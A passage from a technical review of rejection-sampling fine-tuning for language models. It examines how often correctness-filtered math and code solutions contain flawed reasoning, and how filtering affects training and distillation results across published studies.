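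Xu and colleagues built a small language model, TinyV, for the same purpose. Gupta and Joshi report that adding it to a rule-based checker raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6 percent longer. As a reward, xVerify improved on a rule-based checker by only 0.8 points, although it judged answers far more accurately. All these gains come from reinforcement learning, which penalises correct solutions that the checker rejects. RFT only leaves them out of the training data, so it may gain less from recovering them, except on problems where the rules rejected every correct solution.

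Requiring a solution to pass both the correctness filter and the reward model reduces false positives. In the earlier example of a hard problem, where 5 percent of the sampled solutions are sound, 49 percent of those the filter accepts are unsound. If a reward model then removed four in five of the unsound solutions and one in ten of the sound ones, the unsound share would fall to 17 percent. On an easy problem, where nearly all accepted solutions are sound, the reward model would mostly remove sound solutions.

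The measured gains from this kind of filter are small. Hosseini and colleagues found no substantial gain from adding a verifier to unit tests. In software tasks, Slinko and colleagues took trajectories that passed the tests and removed the steps that a second model had flagged, and the score fell.

*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for physical-world tasks, describes a filter that combines a correctness check with a check for agreement among samples, which needs no reward model. The filter keeps only solutions with a correct final answer and favours problems on which the samples agree, because agreement makes a lucky guess less likely. For problems with a single right answer, this largely means favouring those with a high pass rate. If the chance of accepting an unsound solution is similar across problems, the filter will keep fewer false positives, but it will also discard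 many of the hard problems that Tong and colleagues found most useful for training.

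## Right answers from wrong reasoning

Someone has to read the accepted solutions to mathematics problems to find out how many are false positives. Researchers who did this found flaws in between 3 and 53 percent of solutions with correct final answers.

### How people check a solution

Uesato and colleagues gave each annotator a GSM8K problem, its reference solution and a model's solution, and asked for the first step with a major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, or if the model would have to undo it to reach the correct solution. For each model, two annotators checked each of the 200 solutions that had correct answers. Of 91 candidate annotators, 21 qualified by finding the first major mistake in at least three of four test solutions.

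In one problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The question is how many masks he uses every two days. The model calculates 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. It then writes that "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies 6 by 2 and answers 12. The calculations and the answer are right, but the explanation makes no sense. Uesato and colleagues picked this example because its explanation was especially bad.

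Another solution from the same model contains errors that cancel. In the problem, Sam wants to sell 120 crates of bread and sells 20, 15, 12 and 18, which add up to 65, so he falls 55 short. The model takes the total as 55, calculates 120 − 55 = 65, treats 65 as the number sold, and gets the right answer from 120 − 65 = 55. Recomputing the written results, as Yuan and colleagues do, might miss these errors, because both subtractions are correct and the model never writes out the wrong addition.

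The table shows trace error rates before any reranking by a reward model. For each problem, annotators read one solution chosen at random from those that reached the most common answer among 96 samples.

| Training | Both raters found an error | At least one rater found an error | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model, then answer filter | 7.9% | 31.7% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | 4.8% | 18.0% | 11.4% |
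| Human solutions, then answer filter | 4.6% | 19.6% | 12.1% |

The models in the first two rows were about equally accurate on final answers, but the answer-filtered one had a much higher average trace error. The gap is less certain when counting only errors that both raters found, where it is 3.1 points, or about 1.3 standard errors. Adding the answer filter after training on human solutions made no significant difference. The filter therefore may not have made the reasoning worse, but even with it, the prompted model wrote less sound steps than the model trained on human solutions.

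The raters agreed 87 percent of the time, but their kappa was only 0.34 because most solutions are sound, and two people who each flagged 11 percent at random would already agree 80 percent of the time. Agreement was much better on training problems, where many solutions had wrong final answers. After Uesato and colleagues removed unreliable annotators, kappa for locating the first mistake in those solutions was 0.915. Uesato and colleagues also examined five randomly chosen solutions that annotators had flagged and considered one of them correct. The annotator had apparently objected to a blank line before the answer.

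### False positives on competition problems

In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read solutions to harder problems, with 100 from MATH-500, 90 from AIME and 100 from the olympiad-level Omni-MATH. Annotators looked for four types of error but could ignore minor errors that did not affect the answer and mistakes that the model later corrected. The paper does not report how many annotators there were or how often they agreed.

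| Type of error | Example with a correct final answer |
|---|---|
| Jump in reasoning | The model describes a seven-step plan for calculating a ratio, does none of the calculations and states the answer. |
| Logical error | To maximise a sum of coefficients, the model assumes a curve's values at three points and never shows that other values could not give more. |
| Calculation error | The model calculates ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as 3.32 instead of 3.85, but the problem needs only the whole-number part, 3. |
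| Conceptual error | The model reads a tower of 24 powers as a tower of 4, but the last digit is 6 either way. |

Logical errors made up most of the false positives. On AIME, Meta's general-purpose Llama models had higher false-positive rates than the Qwen2.5-Math models, and even Llama-3.1-70B had a higher rate than a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. For Qwen2.5-Math-72B, the rate rose with difficulty, from MATH to AIME to Omni-MATH.

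Wang and colleagues also compared two small Qwen mathematics models on AIME, using a reward model to choose the best of 256 solutions. The false-positive rate was 25.9 percent (7 of 27 correct answers) for a model trained with a variant of GRPO that rewards only correct answers, and 16.0 percent (4 of 25) for the standard instruction-tuned model. Both rates are based on very few solutions.

The lowest rate came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which writes a long train of thought and then a short solution. Annotators found errors in only 2 of its 69 short solutions with correct answers. However, they judged only the short solutions, many of which left out so much detail that their steps were hard to verify.

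### Why more samples do not remove false positives

Wang and colleagues increased the number of samples per problem and tried several ways of choosing among them, including reward models, weighted voting and tree search. Accuracy rose, but a gap always remained between the share of answers that matched the reference and the share that annotators accepted.

Voting cannot close this gap, because false positives and sound solutions count toward the same answer. A reward model can choose a sound solution only if the samples include one. Suppose a model cannot solve a problem soundly but reaches the right answer by luck 1 percent of the time. With 256 samples, it has a 92 percent chance of at least one right answer, but any right answer will be a false positive. Wang and colleagues found that pass@k overstated how much a perfect reward model could gain by choosing among samples. Pass@k was far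 above the accuracy of the reward model's choices when only answers were checked, but the difference was much smaller when the reasoning also had to be sound.

The same problem affects training data when researchers keep sampling until a solution passes. Rao and colleagues measured it by drawing up to eight solutions per problem from Qwen3-8B and grouping the problems by how many attempts it took to get both a passing and a failing solution. Three people with mathematics PhDs read 100 passing solutions from each group, without knowing which group each came from. Two language models judged another 1,000 from each group.

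| Attempts needed | People | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28.0% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35.0% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49.0% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

With 100 solutions per group, the increase from 28 to 35 percent could be chance, but the increase from 28 to 49 percent is about three standard errors and in the direction that the false-positive formula predicts. Only one person read each solution, so agreement between readers can't be measured. Even the lowest rate probably overstates the share in an ordinary RFT training set, because the grouping excludes problems that the model solved every time.

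Some accepted solutions are much worse than a skipped step. In a case study, Rao and colleagues show a solution that the checker accepted for a problem whose reference answer is √2 + 1. The model calculates about 2.42, writes several lines of unrelated words, and ends with 2.414.

### Miracle steps and other flaws

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) provides a more detailed classification. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on final answers alone and sampled four solutions to each of 170 competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of flaws. Four annotators with degree-level mathematics training then read the solutions and revised the list, using search engines and language models. The paper does not report a figure for agreement between the annotators.

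| Flaw | What happens | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | The model divides by *x* without ruling out zero, but *x* is not zero. | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | The model cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4. | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | The model tests a few cases and declares a rule, which happens to be true. | 21 |
| Miracle step | After invalid steps, the right result appears without a derivation. | 21 |
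| Unverified assumption | The model assumes that a triangle is equilateral, and the largest one is. | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | The model finds −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value. | 15 |

Coincidences can be more elaborate than the fraction in the table. In one problem, a point goes through six rounds of a three-part transformation, and the model has to find the starting point. The model counted each part as a whole round, so it undid only two rounds. Its answer was still right because two rounds return every point to where it started, so undoing two has the same effect as undoing six.

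Miracle steps may come from memory. To test this, researchers made the model answer without reasoning and checked whether its 64 most probable answers included the correct one. They did in 83 percent of miracle-step cases, compared with 63 percent of other false positives. The model may have seen the answers in training, but some answers are also easy to guess, and there were few miracle-step cases.

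Newer models made the same kinds of mistakes. The researchers selected 32 problems that their own model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but always through flawed reasoning. Annotators then read one solution per problem from each of four leading models of 2025. Among the solutions with correct answers, they found flaws in 4 of 29 from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. These rates apply only to problems chosen for being prone to false positives. The rate for o4-mini may also be too high because its solutions were so brief that annotators struggled to judge them.

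### The limits of model judges

Reading solutions is slow, so researchers often use a language model instead. In Rao and colleagues' experiment, the model judges reported between a quarter and a half as many false positives as people did, even though the prompt said to fail any unconvincing solution. Wang and colleagues found that even GPT-4o was poor at detecting false positives among 453 solutions that people had already labelled.

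Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite mistake in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. It flagged 295 of the 304 solutions that annotators considered flawed, but also 93 that they considered sound, so nearly a quarter of its 388 flags were false alarms. The paper reports a precision of 98.1 percent, but this is the share of sound solutions among those Gemini accepted. Gemini flagged 45 percent of all the solutions, while the annotators considered 35 percent flawed.

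A more recent check, in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026), looks better. A person examined 180 responses in which GPT-5.6 Sol had reported a wrong step and found that all of them contained one. This measures false alarms but not missed errors. The result may also not hold for solutions with correct final answers, whose errors are harder to recognise.

People who see a model's verdict may also be more likely to agree with it. The person in that check started from the step GPT-5.6 Sol had identified. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), mathematics graduate students similarly saw preliminary verification results while checking solutions by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 to 204 olympiad-type problems.

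### What a rubric reward changed

The paper that classified miracle steps also tried to reduce false positives by replacing the answer-based reward with a score for the whole solution. Gemini wrote a 10-point marking scheme for each training problem, and a small model learned to score solutions against these schemes. Its score was the reward for training Qwen3-4B.

According to Gemini, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113, while irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118. The researchers attribute the rise to longer solutions, which include more checks and so more chances for a harmless mistake. On the six-round problem, for example, the new model found that two rounds cancel and derived the answer correctly, but its solution still counted as a false positive because it made a mistake while checking the answer.

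The annotators' labels show a smaller improvement. They found 251 sound solutions and 152 false positives from the model trained on answers, and 304 and 153 from the model trained with rubrics. The new model therefore produced about a fifth more sound solutions but almost the same number of false positives, and the false-positive rate fell only from 38 to 33 percent. Gemini's counts of each flaw probably show a larger drop partly because they exclude solutions it had given full marks, and so omit any flaws that the rubric missed.

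The paper's largest reported gain is on AIME 2024, where the chance of at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7 to 62.6 percent. Gemini also graded these solutions. It missed only 3 percent of the false positives that annotators found, but a problem counts as soundly solved if Gemini wrongly accepts even one of its 1,024 attempts.

### Whether training on answers favours sound reasoning

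Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that answer-based rewards improve reasoning even though they depend only on the final answer. They were responding to Yue and colleagues, who had found that base models catch up with models trained by reinforcement learning when both get enough attempts, and concluded that the training only makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach.

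Wen and colleagues think that many of the base model's successes are false positives, so they measure CoT-Pass@K, the chance that at least one of *K* samples has both a correct answer and a sound, complete rationale. By this measure, DAPO-Qwen-32B, which was trained on answer correctness, beat its base model at every *K* up to 1,024.

They also give a theoretical argument. Let $a$ be the chance that a rationale is sound, $s$ the chance that a sound rationale leads to the right answer, and $e$ the same chance for an unsound one. The average reward is $\mu = as + (1-a)e$. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, GRPO's expected weights with many samples are

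$$\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{(1-a)(s-e)}{\sigma} \quad \text{(sound)}, \qquad \frac{e-\mu}{\sigma} = -\frac{a(s-e)}{\sigma} \quad \text{(unsound)}.$$

If sound reasoning is more likely to give the right answer ($s > e$), training on average favours sound rationales. With $a = 0.5$, $s = 0.9$ and $e = 0.1$, the average weights are +0.8 for sound rationales and −0.8 for unsound ones. RFT has no negative weights, but its filter similarly raises the share of sound solutions from 50 percent of samples to 90 percent of the training set.

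However, the result holds only on average. In this example, an unsound solution that reaches the right answer gets a weight of +1, the same as a sound one. The average for unsound solutions is negative only because nine in ten of them fail. If a model learns a flawed method that always works on some type of problem, $e$ rises to equal $s$ and the advantage of sound reasoning disappears. Wen and colleagues expect $e$ to fall during training, but the theorem does not prove it will.

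The experiment depends on the accuracy of its judge, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Wen and colleagues report that manual checks confirmed its reliability, but a larger model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 missed at least half of the false positives in Rao and colleagues' experiment. Missed errors would probably raise the base model's score more, if it produces more false positives, so they would not explain the result. A judge that wrongly marks brief solutions as incomplete could explain it, because base models may write less detailed solutions. The manual checks could rule this out only if they gave a separate error rate for each model. In the rubric study, which reported separate rates, Gemini wrongly flagged 16 percent of one model's sound solutions and 17 percent of the other's.

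CoT-Pass@K rises whenever sound solutions become more common, even if flawed solutions with correct answers do too. So even with an accurate judge, it does not measure the share of accepted solutions that are flawed. The finding is therefore compatible with the high trace error that Uesato and colleagues reported for the answer-filtered model.

### Why the rates differ

Problem difficulty has a large effect. Annotators in the rubric study judged the same two models on four problem collections, and the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning ranged from 14 to 53 percent.

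| Problems | Solutions with correct answers | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 316 | 14% |
| AIME 2024 | 71 | 41% |
| AMC 2023 | 236 | 45% |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 53% |

AMC is easier than AIME, so difficulty cannot be the only cause. Some answers are also easier to reach without sound reasoning. If a problem asks for every function that satisfies an equation, a model can guess a simple one such as *f*(*n*) = *n* and confirm that it works. The hard part is proving that there are no others, and the final answer does not show whether the model did this. In GSM8K, by contrast, most of the work is calculating the answer, and a wrong step usually changes it.

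The measured false-positive rate also depends on what counts as an error. Wang and colleagues let annotators ignore minor errors that did not affect the answer, while the miracle-step classification includes neglected preconditions and irrelevant errors. These two categories account for 49 of its 131 classified cases. Without them, the false-positive rate for the model trained on answers would fall from 38 to roughly 24 percent. The boundary is unclear even within Wang and colleagues' study, which counted the miscalculated sum of cube roots as an error although it did not change the answer.

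Stronger models generally had fewer flaws on the same problems, as GPT-5's result suggests, but specialised training can matter more than size. The rate of flaws also depends on how researchers choose solutions. Rao and colleagues left out problems that the model always solved, which raises the rate. Wang and colleagues mostly judged solutions that a reward model had ranked highly, and Uesato and colleagues found that this kind of selection lowered trace error substantially.

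### Unsound and unfaithful rationales

All these studies evaluate whether the written steps justify the answer, not whether they describe how the model reached it. Uesato and colleagues point out that most of a model's reasoning may happen in its internal activations and never appear in the text. A rationale that misrepresents this reasoning is called unfaithful.

A rationale can be sound but unfaithful. A model might have memorized that the answer to the sticker problem is 18 and then generate a correct derivation that played no part in producing that answer, and annotators would accept the solution. A rationale can also be unsound but faithful, if the model really did use 6 stickers per pack to reach its answer.

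Some of the flawed solutions may neither justify the answer nor show where it came from, as when a miracle step comes from memory. For the two flawed solutions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the long train of thought was correct, so the short solutions did not accurately reflect it. But this comparison is only between texts, and the correct train of thought could itself be an inaccurate account of what happened inside the model.

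## What happens when flawed solutions are kept

Researchers have tested whether wrong steps in accepted solutions harm the trained model, and whether a weaker filter makes the harm worse. They have added bad steps to correct solutions, left out the filter, and trained only on solutions that fail it. The added steps did harm the model, but leaving out the filter often made little difference, and some models did better without it. Nearly all the experiments without a filter use distillation, in which a model can learn from a stronger model's failures as well as its successes.

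### Spurious steps in correct solutions

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, studied what models learn from correct solutions alone. They had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems similar to those in GSM8K and MATH, with solutions, and fine-tuned DeepSeekMath-7B and Llama 2-7B on 8,000 to 128,000 of these problem-solution pairs. The error rate fell slowly as the training set size $D$ grew, roughly in proportion to $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH. Doubling the data removes about 10 percent of the remaining errors on GSM8K and 3 percent on MATH.

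The fine-tuned DeepSeekMath model then attempted each synthetic problem 100 times. Setlur and colleagues kept up to four different correct solutions per problem and trained the original model on them. This worked as well as doubling the amount of GPT-4 and Gemini data. Having several solutions per problem explains only part of the gain. When both training sets had one solution per problem, the model's own solutions still gave accuracy more than 1 point higher than GPT-4 and Gemini solutions did. The original model assigned higher probability to these solutions, which may make them easier to learn without memorization.

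When Setlur and colleagues kept the same 8,000 or 16,000 problems and only added more correct solutions, the error rate levelled off, and on GSM8K it eventually rose. They attribute this to spurious steps, which are incorrect or irrelevant steps that still lead to the right answer on some training problems but mislead the model on others.

In one example, Betty has half the money she needs for a \$100 wallet. Her parents give her \$15, her grandparents give her twice as much, and the question is how much more she needs. The model correctly adds the gifts to get \$45. It then writes that the total Betty needs is 100 × 2 = 200, but doesn't use this number. Instead it calculates 100 / 2 = 50 and subtracts 45 to get the right answer, 5. Fine-tuning on this solution makes the false statement more probable, and on a new problem the model might use a similar wrong number in its answer.

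To find such steps, Setlur and colleagues measure how each one changes the model's chance of success. Let $Q_i$ be the probability that the model reaches the right answer if it continues from the end of step $i$. The advantage of the step is

$$A_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1}.$$

Sampling several continuations from each point gives an estimate of $Q$. If four in five continuations succeed when sampled from just before a step, and only one in five succeeds when sampled from just after it, the step has an advantage of −0.6. In Setlur and colleagues' examples, the steps with the lowest advantages were either wrong or irrelevant to the problem.

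They then tested whether spurious steps do harm by adding more of them. They took steps that usually led to wrong answers and inserted them at random places in correct solutions. Every solution still ended with the right answer, so an answer filter would have accepted them all. The model trained on these solutions did worse than the model that had generated the original solutions.

This shows that a training set can pass the filter and still make a model worse, but it exaggerates the effect of ordinary false positives. The inserted steps were unusually misleading, and inserting text at random interrupts the argument, which could do harm even if the text were true. Setlur and colleagues avoided this problem by ranking solutions by their lowest-advantage step, discarding the bottom half and training on the rest. This gave lower error rates than ordinary RFT on GSM8K and MATH, but the set also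 included material from failed solutions, so stricter filtering may not be the only cause. Using failed solutions as negative examples for individual steps had a larger effect, equivalent to using eight times as much synthetic data.

### Leaving out the filter in distillation

Three groups compared filtered and unfiltered training data when distilling from reasoning models, which write long solutions with repeated attempts and checks. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) tested answer verification as one of many choices in building a dataset. *OpenCodeReasoning* (Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2025) compared programs that passed unit tests with programs that failed them. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested training on mathematical solutions with wrong answers.

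The table shows their comparisons at equal numbers of examples. The mathematics scores are averages over several benchmarks, and the code scores are from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent competition problems.

| Model trained | Filtered set | Comparison set | Examples in each set | Score, filtered | Score, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mathematics solutions verified by a GPT model | Random selection | 31,600 | 61.4% | 64.8% |
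| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Code that passed model-written tests | Random selection | 16,000 | 36.0% | 38.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Programs that passed the tests | Programs that failed | 151,251 | 47.0% | 52.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Mathematics solutions with right answers | Solutions with wrong answers | 4,618 | 66.3% | 63.1% |

The filter improved the score only in the last row. The two sets in each row are the same size but may contain different problems, which affects the comparison.

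For the first comparison, Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 solutions with DeepSeek-R1, applied a filter and drew 31,600 examples from what remained. Other filters removed solutions with long paragraphs or text in other languages, or kept the shortest solutions, but in mathematics no filter did better than random selection. Training on all 63,200 solutions gave 65.6 percent. The 3.4-point loss from verification is about 2.4 standard errors, and it includes the effect of any mistakes by the GPT model. The code experiment has a similar weakness, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the tests. These results are therefore stronger evidence against unreliable filters than against filtering in general.

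Guha and colleagues also revisited an earlier dataset of 114,000 examples, whose solutions they had verified by comparing answers and running tests. Training on verified instead of unverified solutions lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 45.0 to 41.9 percent but raised a 32-billion-parameter model's from 62.1 to 64.5 percent. They don't give the size of the unverified set, which was presumably larger because verification only removes examples. The difference in size could explain why the smaller model did worse with verified solutions, but not why the larger one did better.

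In another test on the same dataset, a rule-based checker left only 83,000 examples, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 89.0 to 82.2 percent. Part of the loss may come from having less data. Rule-based checkers also reject many correct answers, so some of the discarded solutions were probably good.

Ahmad and colleagues, who had the largest training sets, ran up to 50 tests on each of 445,618 solutions that DeepSeek-R1 had written for CodeContests problems. Only 34 percent passed. The model trained on all the solutions scored 54.1 percent on LiveCodeBench, 7.1 points more than the model trained on the passing ones, but it had almost three times as much data. With equal amounts of data, a model trained on failing solutions still scored 5.3 points higher than one trained on passing solutions. On CodeContests, the same two models scored 15.5 and 15.3 percent.

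Ahmad and colleagues found that the failing programs came from harder problems, so their comparison varied both correctness and difficulty. They therefore do not conclude that wrong programs are better examples. For their full dataset, they judged a wide range of problems more important than correct solutions, and they kept all 736,712 solutions without checking whether the programs worked.

Li and colleagues trained a model on solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview. Training on solutions with wrong answers raised its average over four mathematics benchmarks from 56.7 to 63.1 percent, two-thirds of the gain from training on solutions with correct answers. Most of the remaining difference comes from AIME 2024, where the model trained on wrong answers solved 9 of the 30 problems and the one trained on correct answers solved 12. One run of each model on so few problems is too little evidence to tell whether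 correct answers helped, but the results show that the model could learn a lot without them.

### Wrong numbers and broken arguments

A solution with a wrong final answer may still be mostly right, so Li and colleagues also damaged correct solutions on purpose. In one set of experiments, they replaced digits with random ones, producing statements such as 1 + 1 = 3. In another, they deleted, inserted or shuffled whole steps in the long reasoning but left the final write-up unchanged.

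| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 56.7% |
| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
| 50% of digits replaced | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits replaced | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Steps deleted, leaving only the final write-up | 49.5% |
| Steps inserted at the highest rate | 44.5% |

The model still gained 5.3 points when 70 percent of the digits were random, but lost the entire gain when the steps were in random order. Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a long solution matters more than the content of its steps. The model still scored 63.0 percent with every sentence containing words such as "wait" or "but" removed, so individual phrases do not explain the effect.

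Random digits imitate real mistakes poorly, however, because they follow no pattern that a model could learn. The exception is when they replace every digit, and in that case accuracy collapsed. By contrast, a model that repeatedly forgets to subtract makes the same mistake in many solutions, and training can reinforce it. The low score after inserting steps also supports the concern that some of the harm in Setlur and colleagues' experiment may have come from the interruption.

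### Joining failed and correct attempts

More recent work uses failed solutions deliberately. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (Deng, Tong and colleagues, 2026) proposes TrajFusion, which combines several attempts at a problem into one training example. Each example starts with one or more wrong solutions, each followed by a fixed sentence that prompts the model to reconsider, and ends with a correct solution.

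For each problem, they draw 16 solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. If $r$ is the share of wrong solutions and $u$ is the number of different wrong answers, the number of wrong attempts to include is

$$k = \min\left(k_{\max}, \lfloor \alpha\, r\, u \rfloor\right),$$

where $\alpha$ and $k_{\max}$ are constants and the brackets mean rounding down. With $\alpha = 1$, a problem with eight wrong solutions and four different wrong answers gets two wrong attempts. If the eight solutions have only two different answers, it gets one. If the model never fails, the example is an ordinary RFT example.

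Deng and colleagues compared TrajFusion with RFT on the same problems and correct solutions. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model trained | Training examples | RFT | TrajFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 15,000 | 27.9% | 34.0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 100,000 | 38.8% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 15,000 | 45.8% | 48.8% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 100,000 | 50.2% | 52.3% |

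The gains ranged from 2 to 6 points and were larger with the smaller training set. The number of examples was equal, but the combined examples were longer, so the TrajFusion models trained on more text. They may also produce longer answers at test time, with more than one attempt at a problem.

Length is at most part of the explanation. In one test on LLaMA3-8B, Deng and colleagues kept the average number of wrong attempts at 1.13 per example and changed only which ones they used. The model scored 43.2 percent on MATH when trained on attempts with different wrong answers, compared with 40.7 percent when trained on attempts that all reached the most common wrong answer. The more accurate model also wrote shorter solutions, averaging 1,056 tokens compared with 1,603.

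TrajFusion still depends on a correctness filter to separate right attempts from wrong ones. Every example ends with a right answer, and problems without a correct solution drop out. The loss covers the wrong attempts, whereas Slinko and colleagues excluded harmful steps from the loss in their software experiments. The model therefore learns to write mistakes, but only in examples where a correction follows.

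### Training only on failed solutions

In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models on failed solutions without adding corrections. They generated solutions to mathematics problems with Qwen3-8B, then trained one copy of each model on correct solutions and another on failed ones, using balanced datasets. The general scores below are averages over MMLU, its harder version MMLU-Pro, and BIG-Bench Hard.

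| Model trained | Mathematics, correct only | Mathematics, failed only | General, correct only | General, failed only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.6% | 37.2% | 41.5% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5% | 53.5% | 51.4% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2% | 63.8% | 65.9% | 75.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 74.1% | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 20.5% | 36.7% | 51.1% |

In mathematics, neither set was consistently better. On the general benchmarks, every model scored 10 to 15 points higher when trained on failed solutions. Tian and colleagues think that failed solutions contain more varied reasoning, which makes the model less likely to overfit. As evidence, they report that the training loss fell more slowly on failed solutions and that the trained models spread their probability over more possible tokens.

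One reason for caution is that many "failed" solutions may not contain a mathematical mistake. Tian and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the errors, and it put 2,599 of the 3,660 failed mathematics solutions in a category called "Evaluation System", compared with 195 logical errors and 27 calculation errors. The name suggests problems with how the answers were checked. If so, many of these solutions could be correct ones marked wrong, and the experiment would partly compare two sets of correct solutions.

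The general scores also seem to depend on whether a model gives its answer in a usable form. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.47 percent on MMLU-Pro, far below chance on a multiple-choice test. Its MMLU score fell from 66.5 percent to 42.0 percent after training on correct mathematics solutions, but only to 62.1 percent after training on failed ones. The larger drop could mean that the model had stopped answering in the expected format rather than become worse at reasoning.

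The advantage of training on failed solutions was smaller when the training problems came from MMLU and the tests were in mathematics. The two smallest Qwen models and Llama scored 3 to 4 points higher with failed solutions, but the two largest Qwen models did not.

Tian and colleagues also propose GLOW, which trains on all solutions and gives more weight to those whose loss fell least since the last pass through the data. On Qwen2.5-7B, GLOW improved results outside the training subject by 5.51 points over training on correct solutions alone. Most of this gain may come from simply training on both correct and incorrect solutions, which beat correct solutions alone by 4.6 points, averaged over the four groups of out-of-domain benchmarks for the mathematics and MMLU training sets.

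### Why the filter has little effect in distillation

On easy mathematics problems, the filter may change little because strong teachers make few errors. This cannot explain Ahmad and colleagues' results, since about two-thirds of the programs in their experiment failed.

A better explanation for that experiment is that filtering removes hard problems. Without a filter, easy and hard problems supply equal numbers of solutions. Filtering improves the solutions but introduces the usual bias towards easy problems.

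Much of a correctness filter's effect can be on which problems remain in the training data. Deng and colleagues found that on DeepMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct was almost always right on about 40 percent of the problems and almost always wrong on about 18 percent. The filter has almost no effect on the first group and removes most of the second. It chooses between good and bad solutions mainly on the remaining 42 percent.

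If this explanation is right, training on correct solutions should work better than training on flawed ones when the problems stay the same. Gureja and colleagues found this for code, although choosing harder problems helped even more. A filter could therefore raise the average quality of the solutions but still lower the model's final score by removing hard problems. Drawing more samples for hard problems, as Tong and colleagues do, keeps more of them in the training data without accepting wrong answers.

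The third explanation is that a model can learn useful habits from long solutions, such as checking a result or trying another method, even if the final answer is wrong. Li and colleagues' experiments support this most directly, because the model kept most of its gain when the answers were wrong but lost it when the steps were shuffled. It also fits Slinko and colleagues' finding that training on failed trajectories alone produced most of the improvement in software tasks. But it applies only if the model doesn't already have these habits. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct already solved 84.8 percent of MATH-500, so it probably had much of the necessary mathematical knowledge and needed to learn how to use it in a long solution.

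These explanations are compatible, and their importance probably varies between experiments. Filter errors add to all of them, particularly when a language model judges the answers or writes the tests.

### When the filter should matter more

In self-training, the filter has a more fundamental role. Suppose a model trains on all its own solutions, right and wrong, sampled at a temperature of 1. The average gradient of the log-probability is then

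$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0,$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The first training step therefore changes nothing on average. With a correctness filter, the same average becomes the gradient of the pass rate, so all the information about what to improve comes from the filter. A lower temperature changes the calculation, but it only favours solutions that the model already finds probable, whether or not they are right.

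In distillation, the samples come from a different model, so the gradient is generally not zero even without a filter. The student learns to imitate the teacher, including its mistakes. This is a good reason not to apply the distillation results to self-training. Guha and colleagues, Ahmad and colleagues, Li and colleagues, Deng and colleagues, and Tian and colleagues all trained on solutions from another model.

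The filter is even more important when self-training is repeated. Without it, a model that exactly reproduced its own samples would have the same pass rate after every round. But with a limited number of samples, a mistake can become more common by chance, and the next round would start from a model that makes it more often. A correctness filter removes the mistake if it makes the answer wrong, but the mistake can remain if the answer is still right.

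In distillation, a filter can also help more when the generator is weak. A student that copied its teacher's solutions perfectly would match the teacher's pass rate on the training problems without a filter, and would reach 100 percent with a perfect filter. Filtering could therefore add at most 5 percentage points if the teacher passes 95 percent of the time, but up to 80 if it passes 20 percent of the time. This calculation is simplified, since real students do not copy perfectly and it ignores new problems.

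Haluptzok and colleagues' puzzle experiment fits this reasoning, since filtering the puzzle-solution pairs from Codex greatly improved GPT-Neo-2.7B. Part of the gain may have come from better puzzles, but the solutions were also short programs, which could teach little about habits such as checking.

Low pass rates make filtering more necessary but also less reliable. If a model rarely solves a problem, nearly all its unfiltered solutions are wrong. By the false-positive formula, many of the solutions that pass an answer check are also unsound. A filter that also checks the steps could help most on such problems.

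## How developers have used the method in released models

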